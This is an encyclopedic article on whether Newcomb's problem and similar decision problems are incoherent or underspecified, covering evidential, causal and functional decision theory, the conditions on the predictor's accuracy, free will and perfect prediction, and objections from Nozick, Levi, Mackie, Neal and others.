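# Objections that Newcomb-like decision problems are incoherent or underspecified

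## Newcomb's problem and what a valid test case needs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what their choices will bring. A player faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents. Earlier, a predictor, which may be a person or a machine, forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all of this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but she does not know what it forecast.

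William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, posed the problem in 1960 but never published it. Wolpert and Benford (2010) write in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that he would have taken only the closed box. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of the problem through a mutual friend and published the first paper on it in 1969. Gardner's March 1974 column in *Scientific American*, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to solve it, of whom 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean toward taking both. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, cited in Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, about 55% of respondents took a side, and about 60% of those chose two boxes.

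### The sums

| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing is that the million is either already in the box or not, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases. The expected utility argument for one-boxing is that the predictor has very probably foreseen the player's choice, in which case she will leave with $1,000 if she takes both boxes and a million if she takes one.

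The dominance argument for two-boxing disappears if the columns of the payoff table are relabelled "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 and $1,001,000 respectively, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, and neither choice is better in both columns. A defender of two-boxing will say that these columns are the wrong ones, because the player's choice helps determine whether the prediction is right but has no effect on what is in the box.

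Two theories of rational choice stand behind these arguments. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the player chooses the act on whose supposition she expects the best outcome, and she counts everything that the act is evidence for. Under causal decision theory (CDT) she chooses the act whose causal effects she expects to be best. The formulas, as Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, states them in a review of a 2018 collection of essays, differ in one place:

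EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | A) × V(Sᵢ & A)

CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(Sᵢ) × V(Sᵢ & A)

Here A is an act, the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world that the act does not causally affect, V is how much the player values a state together with an act, and Pr is her own probability. The EDT formula weights each state by its probability given the act, and the CDT formula weights it by its unconditional probability.

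Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right given the choice the player actually makes, and let R = 0.9. The EDT sums are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

A player who follows EDT takes one box. Let p be the probability that a player who follows CDT assigns to the closed box being full. For her, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every p, so she takes both boxes.

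With the standard prizes, the theories disagree once the predictor is slightly better than chance. Let q₁ be the player's probability that the box is full if she one-boxes, and q₂ the same probability if she two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is better when q₁ × $1,000,000 exceeds q₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when q₁ − q₂ is more than 0.001. For a predictor with accuracy R, q₁ = R and q₂ = 1 − R, so the condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005. Many of the 1974 letter writers reached the same figure. The threshold rises to 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one.

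This threshold is low, and Nozick did not think people's intuitions followed it. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, although the expected values under EDT are then $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick was wrong about this and that many people would still take one. Either way, the theories conflict at accuracies far below the near-certainty of the usual story, so an objection that applies only to near-perfect predictors does not apply to most of the range of R.

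Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third rule. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the player chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. A reliable predictor must have some model of how she decides, so she treats the forecast and her choice as moving together, much as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. With their figure of 99% accuracy, she takes one box, because one-boxing is worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same values. The two theories differ in other cases, such as the smoking lesion, in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so the FDT player smokes, while on the standard reading the EDT player abstains.

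### What makes a case a test

Most decisions can't be used to compare EDT, CDT and FDT because the theories recommend the same act. Someone who takes an umbrella expects to stay dry, whether she counts the umbrella as a cause of dryness or as evidence for it. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, the three theories agree wherever events correlate with the player's act only because the act causes them. A case that separates EDT from CDT needs a state of the world that the act is evidence for but does not cause, and the evidence must be strong enough, given the payoffs, to make the theories recommend different acts. In Newcomb's problem, that state is the content of the closed box. With the standard payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT and CDT disagree when the probability that the closed box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

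But a conflict between theories tests them only if someone knows which answer is right. Nozick looked for a parallel case with an obvious answer. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of the two died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player. Suppose he chooses baseball because that would be evidence that the other man is his father. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nothing the son does now can change who his father is, and he thinks the same holds for the closed box.

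In the same column, Nozick limited this kind of argument. An easy case that resembles a hard one cannot settle it alone, because whatever makes one easy and the other hard might also change the right choice. Anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why one case is harder. He asked the same of the letter writers on the other side, including one who had declared the problem equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and in the open.

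Comparing players' winnings is a less neutral way to find the right answer than it looks, because the result depends on which players are compared. One-boxers leave with the million far more often than two-boxers do. Two-boxers, as Spencer explains, reply by grouping players according to the opportunities they had, that is, by what was in the closed box, and within each group the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. Both comparisons are correct. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, rightly complains that authors often declare that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

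### The conditions for a valid case

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, gives the most explicit list of conditions a case must satisfy to count as Newcomb's problem. There are thirteen, (a) to (m).

Some conditions concern the players, who must be human beings and include one-boxers, two-boxers and people inclined to think carefully. If they were all perfectly rational, they would choose alike and the predictor's task would be trivial. Other conditions concern the predictor and the order of events. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines the player without altering how she thinks, makes its forecast and fills the boxes, whose contents nobody can change afterwards. She deliberates only after this, with ample time, and remains free, in the ordinary sense of the word, to change her mind. The order matters for CDT because if she deliberated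 before the forecast, her thoughts might cause it, and the two theories could then agree on one-boxing.

The remaining conditions concern the predictor's accuracy and the player's outlook. She cares only about the money, in proportion to the amount. She plays once, with no thought for later rounds or other players. She believes the description of the setup, including the value of R, and her evidence is strong enough that she ignores the chance of being mistaken.

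James Joyce and José Luis Bermúdez, both contributors to the 2018 collection, define Newcomb's problem differently. Three of Joyce's five conditions correspond to Neal's on the filling of the boxes, the player's freedom and the predictor's accuracy. The other two are that for each act there is a brain state such that the player is certain she will perform the act if and only if she was in that state earlier, and that the forecast correlates with this state. Neal leaves these two out as an undue restriction on how the predictor works. But Gallow notes that under Joyce's definition, a player who thinks her choice may be unpredictable is not facing Newcomb's problem.

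By Bermúdez's definition, a decision is a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT give different answers to it. Huw Price and Yang Liu, in the same collection, argue that the player should regard one-boxing as a cause of the earlier forecast. If they are right, a CDT player also one-boxes, so the case they call Newcomb's problem is not one by Bermúdez's standard or Joyce's.

Two of Neal's conditions matter most in the objections to Newcomb-like cases. One is that the predictor is right with the same probability R whether a player takes one box or two. Accuracy has to be stated separately for each choice because a predictor with no skill can still have a high overall success rate. Suppose that 990 players in a thousand one-box, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but the closed box is full whatever the player does, so she should take both boxes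 under EDT as well as CDT.

Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that the usual wording, which mentions only a highly accurate predictor, leaves the solution indeterminate for this reason. Neal answers that it is natural to read the accuracy as conditional on the choice, since that measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many players choose each option. Assuming equal accuracy for both choices is then only a convenience, and Joyce allows the two accuracies to differ. If they are R₁ for one-boxers and R₂ for two-boxers, the probability that the million is in the box is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by R₁ + R₂ − 1. Evidential and causal decision theory conflict whenever R₁ + R₂ is more than 1.001. The skill-free predictor has R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0, so its sum of 1 is slightly too low to produce a conflict.

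The other condition is that nothing else the player knows should change that accuracy for her. An outside observer can measure R from past rounds, but under EDT the player has to use her own probabilities, given everything she knows. Call that knowledge B, and let C be the event that the forecast is correct. Neal's condition (k) is then:

Pr(C | one-box & B) = Pr(C | two-box & B) = R

B includes where she lives, what she thought of her decision theory course, and which way she is leaning at the moment.

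A predictor's overall accuracy can easily fail to apply to the person choosing, as in a story by Christopher Viger and two co-authors that Neal criticizes. An oracle named Cassandra, correct 99% of the time, interviews a student and asks only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, which she is. The student takes both boxes, to the approval of her classmates, and finds the closed box empty. The story is meant to poke fun at her, but she had good reason to believe the box was empty before she chose. She knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take two boxes and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on. For her, the probability of a correct forecast given one-boxing is close to zero, whatever Cassandra's record with the public. An EDT player in her place would also take the $1,000.

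Neal tries to repair the case by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has not heard what her classmates think. This repair works if she regards herself as a typical philosophy student. If she decides that her background sets her apart, the 99% figure no longer applies to her and the case fails again.

Randomizing can also break the condition, even when the predictor's average accuracy is as stated. Suppose that half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor always knows which group a player is in but cannot foresee her draw. By predicting each group's more likely choice, it achieves R = 0.8 for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the closed box is full, whichever way her own draw falls. Nozick ruled such players out by stipulating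 that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Neal finds that restriction unmotivated, though he thinks players in the standard case have little reason to randomize.

High accuracy makes the condition easier to believe. A player may well suspect that she is among the 10% whom a 90% predictor gets wrong, but it is harder for her to suppose that she is the one in ten thousand whom a 99.99% predictor gets wrong. Neal also relaxes the equations slightly, requiring only that the probabilities fall within some small distance of R. Bermúdez, by contrast, holds that in realistic cases the player can obtain all the readily available information about the forecast before she decides, so she learns nothing new about it from her eventual choice. Then Pr(Sᵢ | A) equals Pr(Sᵢ) for every state, the gap is zero, and EDT and CDT agree. His claim concerns what a well-informed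 player would know, and it would hold even if predictors were common.

### Four different complaints

Critics of Newcomb-like cases tend to conflate several objections, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Nozick counted 148 letters, of which 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent and four maintained that assuming a predictor leads to a logical contradiction. He had to separate writers who thought the situation physically impossible from those who also thought it inconsistent.

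The most serious objection is that the case is impossible. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies the whole natural specification. If that means the conditions contradict one another, then there is no fact about what the player should do, and the split between one-boxers and two-boxers isn't evidence of anything. Physical impossibility is a much weaker objection. The physicist George Fredericks argued in a letter that the predictor would need information travelling faster than light to foresee every light signal that would reach the player's eyes. Even if he was right, that counts only against a flawless predictor, and the theories already conflict when the predictor's accuracy is 0.6.

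A possible case can still be **incomplete** if it leaves out a fact on which the answer depends. Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's wording fits two different games, and that each camp gives the right answer to the game it has in mind. If they are correct, the dispute is largely about which game is being played, and nobody can use the case against either theory until the story includes the missing fact. Adding one sentence may be enough to fix this, but some additions, like Cassandra's single question, remove the conflict that made the case interesting.

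Arif Ahmed, the editor of the 2018 collection, has called the problem science-fictional, a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". If the case is **unrealistic** in this way, nobody needs advice about it, and perhaps intuitions about it deserve little trust. But a theory that claims to cover every possible decision is still wrong if it gets this one wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz replies, in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, that no actual predictor is necessary, because a player faces the problem as soon as she believes that someone has predicted her choice. Neal replies that someone with present-day technology could build an adequate predictor.

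Finally, a case may be **unfair**, in that the payoffs depend on how the player decides and not on what she does or would do. Yudkowsky and Soares give a deliberately silly example in which a predictor pays people who always choose the alphabetically first option and punishes everyone else. Defenders of CDT sometimes say that Newcomb's predictor similarly rewards irrationality, while Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it responds only to the predicted choice. If a case were unfair, the argument from winnings would fail, because a player's low winnings would not be evidence of a bad decision. EDT and CDT would still give conflicting advice, and anyone with an independent reason for preferring one answer could still use the case.

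## The perfect predictor facing a free chooser

The objection that Newcomb's problem is impossible is strongest in the limit case, where the predictor is certain to be right (R = 1). Suppose the predictor has forecast that the player will take one box, and she is then free to take one or both. If she can take both, she can make the forecast wrong, but this predictor's forecasts cannot be wrong. It seems that a free player and such a predictor cannot both exist, so the problem contradicts itself.

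The argument comes from an older debate about God's knowledge of the future. *Fischer and Fate* gives a compact version. God believes beforehand that Tom will attend a baseball game. If Tom stayed away, God would have been mistaken, which is impossible, so Tom cannot stay away. The same reasoning applies to any being that cannot err.

Philosophers who applied the argument to Newcomb's problem disagreed about which assumption to reject. According to Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), George Schlesinger inferred that an infallible predictor cannot exist. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit inferred that the player has only the illusion of a free choice and must act as if the choice were free. The novelist Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes in support of free will, though he expected to lose a million dollars by doing so. But a perfect predictor would have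 foreseen his choice and left the closed box empty, so the choice would not have shown that he was free.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

According to Craig, the argument confuses two claims. Let P be the statement that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and O the statement that the player one-boxes.

(1) Necessarily, if P then O.

(2) If P, then necessarily O.

The limit case supports at most (1). The conclusion that the player is not free needs (2), which does not follow from (1). Necessarily, if a friend knows that you are sitting down, you are sitting down. But you could still have stood up, and then your friend would not have known you were sitting. Likewise, if the player had taken both boxes, the predictor would have forecast that instead. The forecast shows only that she *will not* take both boxes, not that she *cannot*. Terence Horgan, who defends one-boxing, says that she has the power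 to take one box and the power to take two, but not the power to falsify the forecast.

A more careful version of the objection avoids this mistake. Don Locke pointed out that by the time the player chooses, the forecast lies in the past and nobody can alter it. The objection adds the principle that if you can do nothing about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, then you can do nothing about the other either. Since a perfect predictor's forecast guarantees the player's choice, she can do nothing about her choice. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject the principle or deny that the forecast is out of her hands in the relevant sense. Craig does the latter, because he thinks that although the forecast is past, its content depended on what she was going to choose.

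Which reply works depends on what freedom is. Compatibilists hold that a choice is free if it comes from the person's own wishes and reasoning, even if earlier causes settle how that reasoning will go. On this view, a player in a deterministic world can choose freely, and a predictor who knew enough about her could foresee her choice. She could have done otherwise in the sense that she would have done so if she had judged differently. A compatibilist therefore rejects the added principle and finds no contradiction in the limit case.

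Libertarians about free will hold that a choice is free only if the person could have chosen otherwise given the same past and the same laws of nature. For them the contradiction is real if the predictor works from evidence. If everything that happened before the forecast leaves both choices open, a forecast inferred from those events may turn out wrong. The predictor might still be right every time by luck, or most of the time because players have strong leanings, but it could not be certain. A libertarian who wants certainty has to suppose that the predictor knows the future directly, as Craig holds that God does.

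Newcomb's problem does not require libertarian freedom. The ordinary freedom in Neal's conditions need not imply indeterminism, and he cites Joyce's 2018 essay for a fuller argument that it is compatible with the problem's conditions. Joyce had already defended the player's freedom against Richard Jeffrey, a leading evidential theorist, who came to believe that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all because, he thought, people who face them cannot regard their choices as causes of outcomes and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that a deliberating person's beliefs about her own available acts are closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts. A player may start out thinking that people like her usually take one box, but once she decides to take two, her decision is much better evidence of what she will do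 than statistics about other people. Those statistics therefore give her no reason to think that she lacks control over her choice.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that a free agent's choice cannot always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she does not leave the choice to chance. This is much weaker than the claim that such choices can never be predicted. The obvious problem case is a player who learns the forecast and does the opposite, but in the standard problem the player does not see the forecast.

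### Mackie's survey

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, also concluded that the problem is impossible. He imagined various ways the predictor could have achieved its record and asked what the player should do in each. In every case, he thought, some part of the problem's intended description fails to hold.

| How the seer succeeds | Sensible choice | What fails |
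|---|---|---|
| Trickery: a hidden trapdoor removes the prize if she takes both boxes | One box | Nobody can change the contents after the forecast |
| Backward causation: her choice causes the earlier forecast | One box | Her choice has no effect on the contents |
| Repeated play: the seer learns from her earlier rounds | One box | She plays once |
| Perfect psychology, and she can still shape her character beforehand | Become a one-boxer | She makes her decision at the boxes |
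| Perfect psychology, and her character has already formed | No advice can help | Her choice is open to reasoning |
| Hypnosis: the seer makes her choose as forecast | Two boxes, if she could | She is free |
| Luck, or a method that she may be able to beat | Two boxes | The record is a guide to her own case |

The survey helps explain why people disagree, since someone who privately suspects a trapdoor will one-box for reasons unrelated to evidential decision theory. It is weaker as a proof of impossibility, because the proof works only if the list is complete, and Bermúdez, who has his own doubts about Newcomb's problem, is not convinced that it is.

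The two rows on perfect psychology are also open to question. Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what the player should do if her earlier character determines her choice. But her character may determine her choice through her reasoning. If she is the kind of person who follows the best argument she can find, the quality of the arguments affects what she does, even though the seer can foresee which one will persuade her. According to Neal, Mackie softened his position for cases in which character doesn't rigidly determine the choice.

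The last row includes a good psychological method that fails in rare cases. Mackie thought the best character to have would be one that fools the seer by intending to take one box and switching at the last minute. In repeated play, such a player would have to seem reformed every time, and a competent seer would look for players like this. If the seer's method works as well on her as on anyone else, she faces Newcomb's problem with R slightly below 1. Mackie's advice to take both boxes is then the CDT answer to the problem, and it gives no reason to think the situation cannot occur.

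*Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt 1998) answers Mackie directly by describing a world with an infallible predictor. You find two open boxes. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty but contains a cheque, too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The predictors are "dwarfs", beings many orders of magnitude smaller than you, who live in a classical, deterministic universe. They measure the particles in your body so finely that they can calculate your behaviour up to 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers calculate the motion of planets. No human instrument can detect the particles in the tiny cheque, so you can't read the forecast and then defy it. When the dwarfs push your particles around, the effects take more than 24 hours to reach even the scale of an atomic nucleus, so the dwarfs cannot upset their own forecasts.

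Mackie claimed that the situation "simply cannot occur". One consistent story in which a player deliberates and a predictor is always right is enough to answer that, and Schmidt gives one. His story is set in a universe that is not ours, and it won't satisfy a libertarian about free will, because everything in it is deterministic.

### Backward causation

Schmidt also argues that the player in his story influences the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* describes backward causation as a cause that comes after its effect, and distinguishes it from time travel, which involves a causal loop. In Newcomb's problem, the causal chain would run from the player's choice back to the forecast, then forward to the filling of the box.

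If the player knew that her choice caused the earlier prediction, the puzzle would disappear, as Leslie (1991) observes, because a CDT player would take one box too. Nozick excluded such influence partly for this reason, since he was interested in a forecast that the choice does not affect. Backward causation may well be coherent, but a version of the problem that relies on it can't be used to test the two theories.

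Schmidt uses a weaker sense of influence. He thinks that if you would leave the £1,000 on the table so that the million will have been there, you are treating your act as affecting the past in a simple, practical sense. He grants that his story involves no backward causation in other senses of "causation". Neal sees none in the ordinary sense, and he seems to be right, because the earlier state of your body causes both the forecast and the choice.

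Craig also wants the forecast to depend on the choice without causation. Suppose the player will take one box tomorrow. Then the statement "she will take one box" is already true today, and her choice makes it true. This relation between a statement and the fact it describes is not causal. God knows all true statements, including this one. But Craig explains only why the statement is true, not how anybody comes to know it. He can reply that omniscience is part of God's nature, but a predictor in the physical world needs some physical way to arrive at its forecast.

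One can also describe the dependence without saying what produces it. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) distinguish causal from counterfactual dependence, which concerns what would have happened had the player chosen differently. On their account, two-boxers take the forecast to be independent of the choice, so a player who took both boxes and got $1,000 would have got nothing by taking one. One-boxers assume that the predictor would have been right about the other choice too, so she would have got $1 million by taking one. The paper treats both assumptions as rational and compares the second to measurements on entangled photons, which match although neither causes the other. The case of a perfect predictor seems to favour the one-boxers' assumption, since it allows no wrong forecasts.

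### What certainty does to the dominance argument

With R = 1, two of the four outcomes in the payoff table have probability zero:

| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (probability 0) | $1,000 |
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 (probability 0) |

The dominance argument compares the outcomes within each column. With a perfect predictor, each comparison includes an outcome that the player knows will not happen. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two, which are also the values that EDT assigns.

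A perfect predictor does not change a CDT player's choice, because two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more to her, however likely she thinks it is that the closed box is full. She takes both boxes, certain that she will leave with only $1,000. David Lewis accepted this consequence. He held that, even with an infallible predictor, he would be $1,000 poorer if he took only one box than he will be after taking both. He judged such conditionals by holding the past fixed and asking what would follow from the different act.

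Horgan proposed that, when we ask what would happen if the player chose differently, we should keep the predictor's accuracy and let the past differ, because the player is practically certain that the forecast matches her choice, whatever she believes about what she will choose. Ellery Eells objected that this certainty already presupposes Horgan's way of judging conditionals. Horgan replied that it rests on her beliefs about the setup, not on any conditional. But he eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can consistently refuse to justify Lewis's method by anything more basic.

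Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, and he adds a distinction that matters more for the limit case. An inerrant predictor never in fact errs, while an infallible one could not possibly err. If error is impossible in the strictest sense, there is no possible situation in which the million is in the box and the player takes both. Lewis's method then cannot be applied, because the past cannot stay the same while the player's choice changes, and the one-boxer's conditionals are true.

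Schmidt's dwarfs are not infallible in this sense. We can hold the past fixed, imagine a tiny breach of physical law in the player's brain, and suppose that she takes both boxes and gets £1,001,000. The two-boxer can therefore still argue that the player would have got £1,000 more by taking both boxes, even though the dwarfs are never wrong. Whether R = 1 undermines the dominance argument depends on why the predictor is never wrong.

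In this light, it makes sense that Nozick favoured two boxes in his original problem, where the being is "almost certainly" right, but one box in the limit case. He said that if the predictor sees the future, it is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander who watches you open the box. Then "there is no problem", and you take only the closed box. The predictor's belief depends on what you do, just as the bystander's does.

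The expected values don't justify changing one's choice when the predictor goes from nearly certain to certain. At R = 0.9999, the EDT values are $999,900 for one box and $1,100 for two, and at R = 1 they are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in both cases. Yet Leslie reports that many people would take both boxes given the slightest chance of a wrong prediction. Others would take one box even if the predictor erred 15% of the time, when the EDT values are $850,000 and $151,000. Somebody who switches exactly at R = 1 must be treating certainty as information about how the predictor works. A track record alone could not give her that information, because a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9999 has about a 90% chance of making a thousand correct predictions in a row.

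### Lowering the accuracy

The formal contradiction disappears at R = 0.99 or 0.9, because it depends on the premise that the forecast cannot be wrong. If a player defies the forecast, the predictor was wrong in that case. Even a libertarian about free will can accept this, since strong leanings make a choice predictable most of the time without determining it.

An incompatibilist, who thinks that freedom and predictability exclude each other, may answer that lowering the predictor's accuracy only hides the contradiction in an average. Suppose the predictor reads 80% of players perfectly and tosses a fair coin for the rest, with the same proportions among one-boxers and two-boxers. Its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. On the incompatibilist's view, the readable players have no real choice. The others have a choice, but the predictions about them are coin tosses, so one-boxing is worth $500,000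 to them and two-boxing $501,000, under both EDT and CDT. A player should then take both boxes if she is free, and if she isn't, it doesn't matter what anyone recommends. The same argument works for an accuracy of 0.99, with 98% of players readable.

This argument is good if freedom and readability exclude each other, but a compatibilist denies that they do. Readable players also weigh the options and act on their own judgement, so a player who assumes she is free learns nothing about which group she is in, and her probability that the forecast is right stays at 0.9. The predictor might instead have the same imperfect evidence about everybody, such as an inclination that nine players in ten follow, and then the forecast rules out nobody's choice. If better-than-chance prediction destroyed freedom, very few choices would be free, because friends and spouses routinely predict each other with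 more than the 0.5005 accuracy at which EDT and CDT begin to conflict.

*Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (2026), a blog essay, makes the case for impossibility in terms of what the player knows. It lists four assumptions:

- She knows that the predictor is accurate.
- She knows that she will do whatever she thinks best.
- She knows which choice she thinks best.
- She does not know the forecast.

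Suppose she concludes that one-boxing is best. She can infer that she will one-box, that the predictor forecast this, and that the million is in the box. Now two-boxing seems better. If she had concluded that two-boxing was best, she could have inferred that the closed box was empty. In both cases she knows the forecast, which contradicts the fourth assumption.

The inference is valid if she knows the predictor is perfect. But the standard story only keeps the forecast from her while she is deciding, and the third assumption is false until she has decided. If she decides on two boxes, learning that the closed box is empty gives her no reason to change, because $1,000 is still better than nothing. The inference is more awkward for a one-boxer, who now believes she could take an extra $1,000. One-boxers and two-boxers already disagree about whether that belief should change her mind. At R =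 0.9, she can infer only that the box is probably full, so she still does not know the forecast after deciding. The essay holds that no coherent combination of the assumptions is truly Newcomb's problem, but Nozick's own version, in which the predictor is almost certainly right, never included the first assumption in the strict form the argument needs.

### Whether the real decision comes earlier

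Some philosophers try to reconcile freedom with prediction by placing the decision before the forecast. Simon Burgess divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has all its information. In the first, the player can still influence the forecast, so she should commit herself to taking one box. In the second, she should take both, but by then it is already settled whether she can get almost all of the money. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn goes further and holds that even a player who first considers the question after the forecast had already decided before it, because her deliberation merely reveals a view she already held. Viger and his co-authors similarly treat the choice as the end of a process that began before the forecast, and they compare it to the follow-through of a golf swing.

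In the limit case, the player is a short computer program and the predictor is a competent programmer who reads its code before filling the boxes. Nobody would ask what the program should choose once the predictor has read its code. We would ask instead which program to submit, and one-boxers and two-boxers agree that it should be one that takes one box. This seems to support the view that a human player whom the predictor has already examined is in the same position as the program, and that her behaviour in front of the boxes only carries out a decision already made.

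Neal objects that people can reconsider a long-held view and reach a different conclusion. That is a good answer to Spohn when the predictor is fallible, but it is not enough when the predictor is perfect, because it would have foreseen the reconsideration too.

A better reply is that the argument would rule out earlier decisions too. In a deterministic world, the player's state before the examination also followed from earlier states, going back to before she was born. If a choice cannot be a decision once earlier events have settled it, then she made no decision before the examination either, and neither did the programmer who chose which program to submit. If determinism allows a decision before the forecast, it allows one afterwards. Moving the decision to before the forecast also removes the conflict between the theories, since at that point even a CDT player has reason to become a one-boxer.

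If some events happen by chance, the player's choice could stop being open before the forecast is made. Her thinking at the boxes would then have to make no difference to what she does, as if she were under hypnosis. But if she spends an hour going over the arguments, and would have chosen differently if a different one had convinced her, then her deliberation is one of the causes of her choice, even if the predictor knew how it would end.

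## The predictor whose method and record are left unstated

Even if a free player can face a good predictor, she may not know enough to decide. Statements of the problem usually specify only that the predictor is almost always right. Levi objected in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted in 1978) that this does not determine the probabilities EDT needs.

### What a 99% record leaves open

Schmidtz (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credits Richard Jeffrey with adding a second table to decision theory's table of payoffs, which gives the probability of each state given each act. A predictor's success rate alone does not determine these probabilities. It averages the predictor's accuracy with one-boxers and with two-boxers, weighted by how many players chose each way, and many pairs of accuracies have the same average.

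Suppose that 1,000 people have played, of whom 990 took both boxes and 10 took one. Two predictors with very different skills could each have been right 990 times:

| Predictor | One-boxers it got right | Two-boxers it got right | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts "two boxes" for everybody | 0 of 10 | 990 of 990 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Spots every one-boxer but misjudges ten two-boxers | 10 of 10 | 980 of 990 | $1,000,000 | $11,101 |

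Under EDT, a player who takes these frequencies as her own probabilities should take both boxes in the first row and one box in the second. Under CDT, she should take both boxes in either row. Whether the theories conflict therefore depends on the missing fact.

Levi's objection is correct, but against a 99% record it matters only if nearly all players make the same choice. Let f be the share of players who made the rarer choice. A 99% record gives the least support to one-boxing if all the mistakes fell on that group. The predictor's accuracy is then 1 − 0.01/f with them and 1 with everybody else. EDT and CDT conflict when the two accuracies sum to more than 1.001, which happens when f is above about 0.01001, so a 99% record guarantees the conflict once slightly more than 1% of players have made the rarer choice. Real groups are far more divided. Among the letter writers from 1974 who picked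 one box or two, about 29% would have taken both. A predictor with a 99% record on such a group must have been right about at least 96% of the people who made each choice.

The player might also hear how often each kind of forecast came true, which differs from how often the predictor was right about each kind of player. Suppose a million people play and 10,000 of them take one box. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for five of those 10,000 and two-boxing for everyone else. All five forecasts of one-boxing came true, and so did 99% of the forecasts of two-boxing, which sounds like an excellent record. But only five of the 10,000 one-boxers got the million, so one-boxing is worth $500 on average and two-boxing $1,000. Even an EDT player should therefore take both boxes.

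The obvious repair is to state the predictor's accuracy for each choice. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare do this by making it 99% certain that the large box holds the million if you one-box and 99% certain that it is empty if you two-box. Neal also wants the two accuracies to be equal. A predictor with some skill can always make them equal by randomizing some of its forecasts. For example, if it never misjudges a two-boxer but misjudges 20% of one-boxers, it can change one in six of its "two boxes" forecasts at random to "one box". Its accuracy then rises from 80% to 83.3% with one-boxers and falls from 100% to 83.3% with two-boxers.

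This repair leaves the predictor's method unstated. Pailos (2009), in *La indeterminación de la racionalidad*, argues that the story can be completed in many more ways than Levi imagined, and that this variety explains much of why both answers appeal to people. That is plausible as psychology, but few details of the method matter once the two accuracies are fixed. EDT requires more detail only if the method gives the player evidence about the forecast before she chooses, as Cassandra's single question did. CDT requires only the stipulation that her choice has no effect on the contents of the box.

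The player must also have reason to apply the record to herself. Sjölander complains that authors call probabilities subjective without formally separating them from the facts about the population, and he represents the player's model of the world with a separate variable.

### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford, who hold that the two camps are playing different games, think the trouble goes deeper than a missing number. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Both games concern the joint probability of forecast and choice, that is, the probability of each of the four combinations. Fearful and Realist break it into factors differently:

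Fearful: P(forecast, choice) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

Realist: P(forecast, choice) = P(forecast) × P(choice)

In Fearful's game, the predictor's algorithm fixes P(forecast | choice), and the player controls only P(choice), her probabilities of taking one box or two. If the algorithm is accurate enough, she does best by one-boxing with probability 1. In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(forecast), and the player sets P(choice) independently of it. She does best by two-boxing with probability 1, whatever the predictor has done.

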